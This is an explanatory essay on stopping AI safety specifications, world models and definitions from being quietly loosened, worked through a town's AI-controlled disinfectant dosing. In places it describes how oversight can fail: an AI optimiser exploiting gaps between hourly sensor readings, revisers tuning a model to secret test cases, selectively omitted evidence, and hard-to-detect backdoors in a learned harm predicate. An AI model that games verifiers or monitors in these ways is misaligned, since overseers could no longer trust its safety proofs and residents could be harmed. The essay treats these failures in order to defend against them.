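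Dorf on Law's *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008) says that floating references save lawmaking costs, improve rules and help governments coordinate. It adds that they also delegate lawmaking power, and that they come closer to a surrender of sovereignty as they become harder to revoke. A floating reference in a safety specification is hard to revoke if any amendment to the agreed text needs a unanimous vote, because one party can block its removal. The strict amendment procedure then protects whoever controls the outside document as well as the text.

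Saylor's (2017) concurring opinion in *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)* takes a middle course. He agreed that legislators cannot incorporate future medical texts into a scheme affecting substantial rights, "at least in the absence of" ongoing legislative or administrative review. Similarly, the town could keep the current edition of the toxicology standard fixed and have a committee review each new edition within a set time. A new edition would take effect only if the committee approved it.

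The Pennsylvania ruling also left a gap in the law that took legislators 16 months to fill. The court would not substitute the Fourth Edition, because the statute's wording was plainly "most recent". Without the guide, terms such as "degree of impairment" had no usable meaning, so the court struck out the whole section. McCullough (2026) recounts in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service (Workers' Compensation Appeal Board)* that the new law named the second printing of the Sixth Edition and lowered the threshold from 50 to 35 per cent. It made sense to set both at once, because a percentage has no meaning apart from the method that produces it. To avoid a similar gap, a safety specification with a floating reference should name a fallback version, in case the outside body withdraws its standard or the parties stop trusting it.

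In *Connelly*, a claimant objected that a fixed edition could become outdated. The court rejected the challenge in August 2026, when the Sixth Edition was 18 years old, because legislators had been entitled to adopt it.

People also need to be able to read the rules that bind them. Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, describes complaints from American energy companies about "non-public standards" that they could obtain only for a fee. The federal energy regulator rejected the complaints. Bremer argues that the substance of a regulation should be clear from its own text, and that incorporated material should only supplement it. By that principle, the town would write "more than 4 milligrams per litre at any hour" into the agreed sentence, where only the amendment procedure could change it. This would make the text longer, and the number would take longer to correct if 4 turned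 out to be wrong. Some items, such as a network's weights, are too large to write out. A hash can be used to confirm that such a file is unchanged, but it doesn't help a party that has never been allowed to examine the file.

### What versioned storage would catch

Tracking all these items by hand would be difficult if AI agents were editing the model around the clock. In her 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann sets out what a storage system for such work should do. It would hold models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that software could follow the links between them. It would keep every branch and dead end as provenance, a record of where each version came from. It would also store certificates with the world models they certify.

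Structured storage would catch errors that a text comparison misses. Suppose one engineer merges two pipe junctions in the model while another adds a home to the second junction. An ordinary text merge could accept both edits and leave the home attached to no junction, which would drop its residents from the calculation. Under Ammann's design, the system would report that the merge had broken the constraint that every home must belong to a junction, provided someone had already written that constraint.

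Ammann also asks for "proof-aware writes", which let the database refuse a change unless a valid proof comes with it. The town's database could refuse any dosing plan without a proof that it meets the specification under the stored model. That would stop an operator from loading plan C with an old or forged certificate. But raising the threshold to 5 mg/L is a well-formed edit, and after it plan C has a valid proof. The provenance record would show who raised the threshold and when. To block the edit, the parties would have to require a proof that a new definition permits nothing the old one forbade.

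Stored theorems are true only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", as Ammann puts it. The checker accepts axioms without proof, so they belong on the dependency list. If an engineer adds an axiom that the dosing valve always closes on command, the checker will accept proofs that ignore the stuck valve. Two axioms that contradict each other are worse, because in ordinary logic they can be used to prove anything, including that every plan is safe.

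The design also lets each agent work on its own copy of the database and send its changes to the others later. "The current version" can then mean different things on two machines at the same time. A floating reference therefore needs to specify one authoritative copy, or two verifiers may return different results for the same plan.

A regulator who receives a certificate must also know that it applies to the system running at the waterworks. Ammann treats this as an open problem and points to work on supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a plan passes under a secret model with a given hash, but the regulator still couldn't see whether that model includes the stuck valve.

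### How a recorded baseline can still fail

People can list only the dependencies they know about. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware behaves as designed, so a dependency list may omit its physics. The paper describes a proposed remedy that builds up from simple components, including sensors and memory, each with a physics-based proof and a way to reveal tampering. This extends the list to the hardware but requires proving much more.

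The town could also miss something more ordinary, such as a change in the strength of its disinfectant solution. Suppose its pump measures out the solution in litres, and the model assumes a strength of 12 per cent. If the supplier starts delivering 15 per cent solution, every litre contains a quarter more disinfectant, and a tap with a predicted concentration of 3.5 mg/L receives about 4.4 mg/L. All the hashes still match, because the strength was in a purchasing contract that nobody had listed.

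A fixed model can also become wrong because the world changes. Suppose water leaves the works with 5 mg/L of disinfectant and loses 30 per cent of it before reaching the first homes, which therefore receive 3.5 mg/L. The company then replaces the old iron main with plastic, and the loss falls to 10 per cent. The first homes now receive 4.5 mg/L, but the verifier still approves the plan using the old figure. The permitted set has not changed, so by definition the specification has not been loosened, but a permitted plan now does what the parties meant to forbid.

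The AI system's presence can also make a model outdated. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without human intervention. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test results may no longer apply. The monitor that runs alongside the system can detect such changes. The parties also need to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, since a rule that forbids all changes to the baseline would also forbid repairing the model.

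No instrument can monitor a change in what a word means to the people who agreed to it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace such a change in "safety". They start from the definition common in safety engineering: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in discussions of AI the word has spread "horizontally" to new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and "vertically" to milder ones, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. This expansion encourages developers to consider more of the harms their systems can cause, but it has also brought disputes between research communities that use the same word for different aims. Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether it is good overall.

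The meaning of "harmful" could widen in the same way. If residents came to regard skin irritation at 3 mg/L as harm, they would read the agreed sentence as forbidding doses that the verifier allowed. The file and the permitted set would be unchanged, but residents would expect more protection than had been proved. If the predicate were learned, retraining could bring in the new meaning, because doctors labelling cases in ten years' time would use the word as people use it then. A baseline should therefore record, with each definition, its date, the reasons for it and some borderline cases with the verdicts the parties intended, so that later readers can tell what the word meant to the people who approved it.

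### Specifications that depend less on the model

If a specification has fewer dependencies, the parties have fewer items to record and guard. At the extreme, it can do without a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues put this option, in which the specification must hold in every possible world, at the top of their scale for world models. The rule against commanding the pump above a set rate can meet this standard.

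But such a rule limits commands, while residents care about doses. The concentration in the water is the dosing rate divided by the flow. A pump running at its limit of 3 grams a minute gives 3 mg/L when 1,000 litres a minute pass through the works, but 6 mg/L on a quiet night when the flow drops to 500. To turn the limit on commands into a limit on doses, the town has to assume a minimum flow, which is a claim about the world. It also can't require safe doses in every possible world, because in some of them the water is contaminated before it reaches the works, and no plan would pass.

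Dalrymple and colleagues list some useful tasks that need little modelling, such as building computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Even the synthesiser depends on a definition, because somebody must maintain the list of pathogens it must not make.

A second approach is to limit quantities that instruments measure directly. The town could require that no sensor at 12 named taps reads above 4 mg/L. Anyone can check this against the log without a pipe model. But a log covers only what has already happened, so approving a plan in advance still requires a prediction. The rule also protects only the places and times that the sensors cover. If they sample once an hour, a 20-minute pulse above the limit can pass between readings. An AI system searching for cheap plans might find one that produces such pulses. This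 would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

The parties can also adopt a conservative condition, one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For the town, this could be a limit on the water leaving the works. If the pipes start within the limit and nothing adds disinfectant further along, no tap can receive stronger water than the works sent out, so

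P(some resident receives more than 4 mg/L) ≤ P(water leaving the works exceeds 4 mg/L).

If the right-hand side is below 1 in 10,000, the left-hand side is too. The calculation no longer needs the register of homes, the breakdown rate or most of the pipe model, and replacing the iron main could not invalidate it.

However, the condition also rejects safe plans. With the old main, water leaving the works at 5 mg/L reached the first homes at 3.5 mg/L, which was within the limit, but the new condition forbids a dose of 5 mg/L. If water loses 90 per cent of its disinfectant by the far end of the network and needs 0.5 mg/L there to keep germs down, it has to leave the works with at least 5 mg/L, so no plan can meet both that minimum and the new condition. The town could add a second dosing station halfway along the network, but then the assumption that nothing adds disinfectant downstream would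 be false.

The condition also blocks only one of the four ways plan C became permitted. Excluding private branch pipes now has no effect, because the calculation no longer uses the term "resident". Raising the threshold, deleting the stuck valve and averaging over a day would all still lower the computed risk.

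## Testing whether a proposed change permits more than before

Signed hashes can show that someone has edited the world model or the definitions, but not whether the edit permits plans that the parties had forbidden. To find that out, somebody has to compare the set of plans permitted before the change with the set permitted after it.

Write M′ and D′ for the proposed world model and definitions. The change loosens the specification if

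Perm(S, M′, D′) contains a plan that is not in Perm(S, M, D).

A plan that passes only after the change is called a witness, and one witness is enough to prove that the change loosened the specification. Plan C, for example, is a witness for both the higher threshold for "harmful" and the deletion of the stuck valve. A reviewer can check a witness by running the plan through both models, without understanding the edit. Failing to find a witness rules out a loosening only if the search covered every plan.

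The reviewer should test the old and new models with the same verifier and the same settings. If a better verifier is introduced with the new model, the reviewer should run it on the old model too.

### Changes that loosen and tighten at once

Suppose the town's engineers propose a new pipe model that describes mixing in the tanks differently. It gives these risks:

| Plan | Risk per 10,000 at the baseline | Risk per 10,000 under the new model | Effect |
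|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | Still permitted |
| B | 0.8 | 1.3 | Newly forbidden |
| C | 6.0 | 0.9 | Newly permitted |

The permitted set changes from {A, B} to {A, C}. Neither set contains the other, so the rule is neither looser nor tighter overall. But plan C is a witness because only the new model permits it, so the change still counts as a loosening and needs review. A reviewer who only counted permitted plans would miss this, since there are two before and two after, and one who looked only at plan B would think the new model was stricter. The comparison doesn't show whether plan C is dangerous or the old model overestimated its risk.

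Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe (2014), in *An Interim Summary on Semantic Model Differencing*, describe the same kind of comparison for the diagrams that software engineers use to design programs. They argue that even a complete list of textual edits may not reveal what the edits do, because two models with nearly the same text can mean very different things. In the town's files, changing 4 to 5 alters one character and lets plan C through, whereas renaming every pipe junction alters thousands of lines and no verdicts. Their basic operation works in one direction:

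diff(e₁, e₂) = everything that e₁ allows and e₂ does not.

For the town, diff(new, old) is {C} and diff(old, new) is {B}. A full comparison needs both and has four possible results. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from Amazon Web Services, presents a tool that reports the same four results for access rules, which state who may do what with which files.

| Newly permitted | Newly forbidden | Maoz and colleagues' term | AWS's term |
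|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Something | Nothing | Abstraction | More permissive |
| Nothing | Something | Refinement | Less permissive |
| Something | Something | Incomparable | Incomparable |

A change loosens the specification if the result is "more permissive" or "incomparable".

In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application lets users view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into three shorter ones, including one that forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new rules, which look equivalent to the old one, are less permissive because owners can no longer see their private photos. After the developer corrects the rules, the tool proves that the two versions allow exactly the same requests.

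The tool turns both versions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request on which they disagree. If the solver finds none, none exists. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves this for five such analyses, assuming that the solver is correct. When the versions disagree, the tool returns a request that shows the difference. In a trial on eight sample applications, a typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three. The proofs cover a reference implementation of the tool. AWS runs a faster implementation in another programming language and compares the two on random inputs every day.

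Access rules are much easier to compare than dosing plans. A rule either allows a request or denies it, with no probabilities, and Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a solver to decide every question of this kind. The town's verifier has to compute a probability for each plan, and the number of possible plans is unlimited. If the AI system could choose only from a few hundred fixed plans, the town could run them all through both models. Otherwise, it needs a way to compare the models without checking every plan.

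### Which version to compare with

AWS offers a similar check for the policies that control access to its cloud services. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, a developer can test whether an edited policy grants new access compared with a reference policy, such as an existing version. AWS also shows how to run the check automatically each time a developer proposes a change to the main copy. Because the result depends on the reference, an edited safety specification should be compared with the ratified baseline, not the version in use the day before.

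Suppose plan C's computed risk is 6.0 in the baseline model of the town, and engineers revise the model 18 times, lowering that risk by 10 per cent each time. After 17 revisions, the risk is still just above 1.0 and the plan is forbidden. The 18th brings it down to 0.9. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one finds no witness until the last step, when the change from 1.0 to 0.9 looks trivial. Comparing the last version with the baseline shows the full drop from 6.0 to 0.9. If the reviewer approves the 18th revision, later comparisons with the previous version won't flag plan C, because both versions permit it.

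Comparing a proposed change with the previous version can also raise false alarms. Suppose the parties approved a baseline that permits plan B, a revision in March forbids it, and a correction in April restores it. Plan B then looks newly permitted in April, although the baseline already permitted it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same principle to medical devices. Manufacturers can make many small software changes without asking for a new clearance. But in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the FDA tells them to compare each modified device with the one in their most recently cleared submission, and to submit again once the cumulative effect crosses the regulatory threshold. They must also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. The town has reason to do the same, because one edit might lower plan C's risk to 2.0 and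 another might lower it to 2.5, each leaving the plan forbidden, while both together lower it to 0.8 and permit the plan.

### Actions that the baseline lacks

Suppose the water company builds a second dosing station halfway along the network, and the new model includes commands for its pump but the baseline model does not. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, so the baseline model cannot be used to compute the risk of a plan that uses the new pump.

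One way to fill the gap is to add the missing commands to the old model and assume they have no effect. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) uses this convention when a system has actions that its specification does not mention. This convention makes sense if the specification is meant to ignore those actions, but for the town it would hide a loosening. If a plan ran the first pump as in plan A and the second at full power, the old model would give it plan A's risk of 0.2, and the comparison would treat the plan as already permitted.

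It is safer to count every plan that uses a new action as forbidden at the baseline. Any such plan that passes under the new model is then a witness that the change permits more than before, and the parties have to decide deliberately whether to allow use of the second station. The reviewer should still compare the results under both models for plans that use only the first pump, because the new model may have changed their estimated risks too.

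Renaming an action can also make it look new. Maoz and colleagues suggest matching renamed parts before running the comparison, which then returns a mapping between the two versions and a set of witnesses. Someone needs to check the mapping, because if it matches a small pump in the old model with a large one in the new model, the comparison will treat two different plans as the same.

### A cheaper test for the world model

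The parties can sometimes rule out witnesses without comparing plans. If the new model over-approximates the old one, meaning that it allows for everything the old one allowed for and perhaps more, then any plan that is safe under the new model is also safe under the old one.

Dalrymple and colleagues define this relation, which they call sound abstraction, between a detailed model and a coarser one:

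- X is the set of detailed states, and f: X → ΔX gives the probabilities of the next detailed state.
- A is the set of coarser states (it has nothing to do with plan A), and g: A → ΔA gives the probabilities of the next coarse state.
- a: X → 𝒫A links each detailed state to the coarse states that can stand for it.

The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. There are two ways to get from a detailed state today to a coarse description of tomorrow. On the left, the detailed model runs for one step and someone then describes the result coarsely. On the right, someone describes today's state coarsely and the coarse model then runs for one step. The condition is that the right-hand side must allow for everything the left-hand side can produce. To test a change, the parties put the old model in the place of the detailed one and the new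 model in the place of the coarse one. The condition has to hold for every action the AI system can take.

Two models whose only states are "safe" and "overdosed" show why the direction matters. In both, one step lasts 30 days, so they can differ only in the probability that a given plan takes the town from "safe" to "overdosed".

| Change | Old model, per 10,000 | New model, per 10,000 | Worst case in the new model | Worst case in the old model |
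|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening the range | Exactly 0.7 | Anything from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.9, passes | 0.7, passes |
| Narrowing the range | Anything from 0.4 to 6.0 | Exactly 0.7 | 0.7, passes | 6.0, fails |

When the range widens, the new model still covers the old figure of 0.7. The verifier assumes the worst case, so a plan that passes must be safe at 0.7 as well as at 0.9, and the proof carries over to the old model. When the range narrows, the old model covers the new one. The new proof shows that the plan is safe at a probability of 0.7, but the old model also allowed for 0.6. The plan passes under the new model and fails under the old one, so it is a witness that the change permits more than before. Deleting the quiet night from the list of demand patterns narrows the model in this way.

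The definition of harm must count a coarse state as harmful if that state can stand for any harmful detailed state. The switch to daily averages breaks this condition because a day with a harmful peak can have a harmless average, so a proof about daily averages doesn't guarantee that each hour is safe.

Engineers already use this kind of relation to design controllers. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) replaces a complicated system with a simpler model that gives an interval for each probability. As long as the real probabilities lie inside the intervals, guarantees proved for the simpler model also hold for the system. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) addresses the further requirement that a controller designed for the coarse model must translate into one for the detailed system. A plan that sets one pump rate per day translates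 easily into hourly commands, but with a plan to "keep tomorrow's average at 2 mg/L", someone must first work out which commands would achieve it.

For models with a finite number of states, a program can check a closely related condition fairly quickly. The algorithm in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* starts by treating every state in one model as a match for every state in the other. It then repeatedly removes pairs that break the condition until none are left. It runs in polynomial time, so doubling the size of the models multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor.

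However, a change can fail the test without loosening anything. If the new model lowers plan A's risk from exactly 0.2 to exactly 0.1, it no longer covers the old figure, but plan A was already permitted. After a failure, the parties have to go back to looking for witnesses. A change that passes may also rule out useful plans. A model that gives plan B a risk range of 0.8 to 1.3 covers the baseline figure but forbids the plan.

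### Additions to definitions written in logic

Some definitions are logical statements, such as "every resident lives in a registered home". If someone adds statements without removing any, the parties can test whether the result is a conservative extension of the original definitions, meaning that it leads to no new conclusions that can be stated in the original vocabulary. It may still lead to new conclusions about terms that the addition introduces.

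*Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) studies this test for description logics, which are languages for defining categories and the relations between them. (An "ontology" here is a set of such definitions.) The paper also gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. If a category described in the original vocabulary could have members before the addition, it must still be able to have members afterwards. A category that fails this condition is called a witness concept.

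Their example concerns web services, programs that other programs can call over the internet:

1. The original definitions state that every web service has a provider, an input and an output.
2. A developer introduces a new category, "mywebservice", for web services that take an integer and an array (a list of values) as inputs, and states that no integer is an array. This is a conservative extension, because it leaves open everything that was possible for web services in general.
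3. The developer then adds that every mywebservice also takes a user ID as an input, and that no user ID is an integer or an array. This is not a conservative extension of the definitions in step 2.

The witness concept is a mywebservice whose inputs are all integers or arrays. Such a service could exist after step 2, but step 3 rules it out by also requiring a user ID. The developer has to decide whether they meant to exclude it.

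The town's definitions already contain the terms "contractor" and "resident". Suppose someone adds an axiom that no contractor is a resident, perhaps because separate workplace rules cover contractors. The witness concept is "contractor and resident". The old definitions allow for a plumber who works for the water company and lives in the town, but the new ones rule this out. If the model then leaves out the doses the plumber receives at home, a plan that overdoses only contractors' homes can pass.

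An axiom that rules out a kind of person can permit a plan that was previously rejected, because the specification no longer has to hold for such people. A conservative extension can't do this if the claim that a plan is safe can be stated in the old vocabulary, because that claim can be proved from the extended definitions only if it could already be proved from the old ones.

The contractor axiom is relatively easy to test because it uses no new terms. Ghilardi and colleagues show that testing an addition of this kind only requires checking whether the excluded category could have had members under the old definitions. Standard reasoning programs for description logics can already do this check. An addition that only names a combination of old terms, such as "branch resident" for a resident on a private branch pipe, is always conservative and needs no test.

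The test doesn't apply when an edit replaces a statement. Raising the threshold for "harmful" from 4 to 5 mg/L, for example, removes one statement and adds another, so the new definitions don't contain all the old ones. The parties then have to compare what the specification permits before and after the edit.

The result also depends on what the logic can express. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, by Lutz, Walther and Wolter, gives an example in which the original definitions state that every lecture has a subject. Someone then adds that every introductory lecture on theoretical computer science covers both automata theory and complexity theory, and that these are different subjects. If the logic can count, "an introductory lecture with at most one subject" is a witness concept, because the addition makes such a lecture impossible. A logic that can't count has no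 way to express this concept, and the same addition is conservative. The parties should therefore use a logic that can express everything the specification can. This is demanding for the town, because its specification involves arithmetic and probabilities, which ordinary description logics can't express.

The test can be very slow even for simple logics. Ghilardi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an extension is conservative is 2EXPTIME-complete in ALC, a basic description logic with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "only". In the worst case, the time needed grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the addition. For n = 5 this is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. The time grows more slowly, though still exponentially, with the size of the original definitions, so a short addition to a long set of definitions may be manageable. But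 the shortest witness concept can be far too long for anyone to read.

Lutz and colleagues found that the problem stays in the same complexity class if the logic can also count and follow relations in both directions. If it can also refer to particular individuals by name, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. The problem is also undecidable for OWL DL, a widely used ontology language.

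### When the models are too large to compare

A realistic model of a town's water supply has continuous flows, thousands of pipes and perhaps a learned predicate for "harmful". The parties will rarely be able to compare two such models exactly, but they can build a case library, which is a set of plans and situations with the verdicts they intend. After each proposed change, a program runs all the cases again and reports every verdict that differs. Software engineers call this regression testing. The town's library might include these cases:

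| Case | Intended verdict | Change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Forbidden | A higher threshold or a missing valve failure |
| 4.8 mg/L at a tap for one hour, then 1 mg/L for 23 hours | Harmful | A switch to daily averages |
| A family on a private branch pipe | Residents | A narrower definition of "resident" |
| A contractor who lives in the town | Resident | The contractor axiom |
| A short, strong dose to an infant | Harmful | A faulty retraining of the learned predicate |
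| A plan with a computed risk of 1.1 per 10,000 | Forbidden | A small reduction in all computed risks |

Cases close to the limit are the most sensitive. An edit that lowers every risk by 15 per cent leaves plan C forbidden at 5.1, but lowers the plan at 1.1 to about 0.94, which is permitted.

The library itself needs protection. If the people or AI systems that revise the model can edit the cases, they can delete the ones that fail. If they can read all the cases, they may adjust the model until it gives the right verdict on each one but still gives the wrong verdict on similar plans. The parties can include the library in the signed baseline and keep some of the cases secret from whoever writes the model.

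Even a good library covers only the situations that somebody thought of, so the parties should also search for new witnesses. They are looking for a plan p with

new risk(p) ≤ 1 < old risk(p),

where both risks are per 10,000. A search program can start with plans that the baseline narrowly forbids and adjust the pump rates to lower the new risk while keeping the old one above the limit. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (2014) makes one such search finite by limiting the number of objects a witness can contain. The town could similarly consider only plans that use a fixed list of pump rates and change the rate at most ten times. If it checked all of these and found no witness, there could still be one with 11 changes.

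A search may also return thousands of nearly identical witnesses. *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (2014) proposes sorting them into groups and showing the reviewer one from each. A poor choice of groups can hide important differences. If the town grouped plans by the total amount of disinfectant they use, a plan with a steady dose could represent one that delivers the same amount in short peaks, and the reviewer would not see the peaks.

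If the search finds no witnesses, random sampling can put an upper limit on how common they are. By the same arithmetic as for errors in the model, if 30,000 random plans include no witness, the town can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the plans it sampled from are witnesses. But an AI system that searches a million such plans for the cheapest could still find almost 100 witnesses, and it will choose one if it is the cheapest plan.

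Dalrymple and colleagues warn that any empirical test relies on the test inputs being similar to those the system will receive in use, and that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They also note that someone could plant a backdoor in an AI model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A backdoor in the town's learned predicate might make it classify a harmful dose as safe only when the dose follows one unusual pattern, which random sampling would almost never produce.

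The town can get a more relevant sample by letting the AI system plan under the new model in a simulation and checking its proposals against the baseline. If the new model goes into service, the operator can keep running each plan through both models before sending commands to the pump. A plan that passes under the new model and fails under the old one is a witness, which someone can review before it affects anyone's water. The extra computing is modest because the operator checks only the plans that the AI system proposes.

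Sometimes nobody can usefully estimate what the tests have missed. According to the FDA guidance, software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistical methods can't determine how likely they are. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the guidance recommends judging the risk by the severity of the harm alone. The town could apply the same rule to edits it can't test properly. It would then be much stricter with an edit that could lead to a street being poisoned than with one that could, at worst, leave the water tasting of chlorine, even if nobody had found a witness to either.

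## Telling a better estimate from a weaker rule

Comparing permitted sets can show that a new model permits plan C, but not whether it should. If the town's engineers guessed how often the dosing valve sticks, and tests then show that it sticks far less often than they guessed, plan C was safe all along. The main objection to guarding the world model as closely as the agreed text is that a more accurate model may rightly permit more, and keeping the old one wastes money on needlessly cautious plans.

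Freezing a model can also be unsafe, as when the town replaced its iron main and the old figure for disinfectant loss became too high. Robots have the same problem. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter, which overrides a robot's commands only when necessary to prevent a failure, that recalculates what is safe while the robot moves. In trials on ground vehicles and quadcopters, it adapted to new obstacles and to wind that the original model had left out. A frozen filter merely sends the robot on a detour if an obstacle disappears, but it may let the robot hit a new one.

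### Text, permitted set and real risk

The agreed text, the permitted set and the real risk of the permitted plans can change independently. A plan's real risk is the actual probability that it would give some resident a harmful dose within 30 days, using the ratified definitions of "harmful" and "resident". The table shows four separate changes from the baseline, assuming the baseline figures for plans A and B are correct.

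| Change | Agreed text | Permitted set | Highest real risk of any permitted plan, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Same | A, B | 0.8 |
| An editor rewrites "1 in 10,000" as "0.01 per cent" | Different | A, B | 0.8 |
| Tests correctly show that plan C's risk is 0.7 | Same | A, B, C | 0.8 |
| A committee raises the threshold to 5 mg/L, and plan C's real risk is 6.0 | Same | A, B, C | 6.0 |
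| A new water main raises plan B's real risk to 2.0 | Same | A, B | 2.0 |

The valve tests and the higher threshold change the permitted set in the same way, but the tests improve the estimate, while the threshold weakens the rule. They differ only in real risk, which nobody can observe directly.

A reviewer can start by asking whether the change makes a testable prediction. Someone can check a new figure for the valve against valve tests, and a new breakdown rate against concentrations measured at the taps. Limiting "resident" to people whom the company supplies directly predicts nothing, so no data could show that it is a better estimate. A higher threshold for "harmful" combines a testable claim about a dose's effects on people with a value judgement about what counts as harm. The parties should separate the two and treat only the claim about effects as evidence.

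### How evidence can loosen a rule

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee can rest on a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. New data can change the permitted set automatically if the guarantee rests on a set of models or a distribution, but with a single model, the permitted set changes only when someone edits or replaces the model.

Suppose the town has two models. In model 1, the new valve is reliable and plan C's risk is 0.7 per 10,000. In model 2, the valve sticks as often as the old one did and the risk is 6.0 per 10,000. If the guarantee must hold for both models, the verifier uses the higher risk and forbids plan C. If data then rule out model 2, the verifier uses 0.7 and plan C passes.

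Removing a model can never shrink the permitted set, for the same reason that deleting the quiet night from the list of demand patterns could only loosen the specification. If K is what remains of the original set L, with at least one model left, then

highest risk of a plan under any model in K ≤ highest risk of that plan under any model in L,

so every plan that passed before still passes. A system that learns only by eliminating models can therefore only become more permissive. If it eliminates a wrong model, the result is a better estimate. If it eliminates the right one, the result may be a weaker rule.

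The town could instead give each model a weight, equal to the probability that it is correct, and use the average risk:

| Weight of model 1 | Weight of model 2 | Plan C's average risk per 10,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 6.0 = 1.23 | Forbidden |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 6.0 = 0.965 | Permitted |

By Bayes' rule, new data multiply the odds on model 1 by how many times more likely the data are under model 1 than under model 2. Raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, as in the table, takes data about 2.1 times more likely under model 1. A factor of just over 1.85 would be enough to bring plan C within the limit. This is weak evidence, comparable to a single toss that lands heads, which is twice as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one.

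Plan C's own safety record could hardly provide even this much evidence, because accidents are rare under both models. Reaching a factor of 2.1 would take about 117 years without an accident. The evidence must come from elsewhere, such as inspections of the valve, and somebody has to choose which inspections to count.

An engineer can change the verifier's verdict by omitting evidence, without changing the specification, the definitions or either model. Suppose the valve closes properly in 99 per cent of inspections under model 1 and in 90 per cent under model 2. Each successful inspection multiplies the odds on model 1 by 1.1, so eight of them multiply the odds by 2.14. One inspection in which the valve sticks divides the odds by 10. If an engineer reports the eight successes and omits one failure, the verifier calculates a risk of 0.96 for plan C, and the plan passes. With the failure included,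 the risk is about 2.5 and the plan fails.

### Keeping unlikely models in play

The parties can ask for more evidence before they disregard a dangerous model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions can understate the risk if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest prediction never understates the risk, but it may greatly overstate it.

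In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the paper proposes taking the worst case over only the plausible ones. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The authors prove that if

α < δ × (the starting weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out, however long the system runs and however often it updates.

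In the town's case, model 2 stays in play while its weight is at least α. From a starting weight of 0.1, the choice of α has these effects:

| Method | Data must favour model 1 by a factor of more than | Chance of wrongly dropping model 2 if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both models | 1.85 | Does not apply |
| Worst case, α = 0.01 | 11 | At most 10 per cent |
| Worst case, α = 0.001 | 111 | At most 1 per cent |

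The value of α therefore belongs in the ratified baseline, because whoever sets it decides how much evidence is enough to permit plan C.

Bengio and colleagues tested these methods in a simple simulation. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the method performed much like averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The worst-case method has a proof, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to balance safety and usefulness better.

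The proof also requires the true theory to have a starting weight above zero. If neither of the town's models includes a valve that sticks, no inspection result can add that possibility.

Under this design, data can affect what "harm" means. The paper assumes that different theories may interpret the safety specification differently. In its example, two theories differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can tell the theories apart. If a sensor misses an overdose, the data will favour the theory about records, although nobody has edited the definition. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the AI system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

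### Verification-preserving model updates

An early method for changing a model together with its safety proof came from Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. They work with controllers that learn by trial and error, and write each safety claim in this form:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

This means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", "safe" is true however many times the controller acts ("ctrl") and the physical world responds ("plant"). For the town, "plant" would describe the pipes and "safe" might be "no tap receives water above 4 mg/L". The formula contains no probabilities, so it is stricter than the town's actual rule.

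A verification-preserving model update takes such a formula and its proof and produces a new formula with a new proof. Fulton and Platzer describe five such updates: replacing unknown parameters with measured values, adding a term for disturbances, replacing worst-case bounds with closer approximations, turning a fixed obstacle into a moving one, and learning the equations from data. Some of these would make a controller more cautious, and others less cautious.

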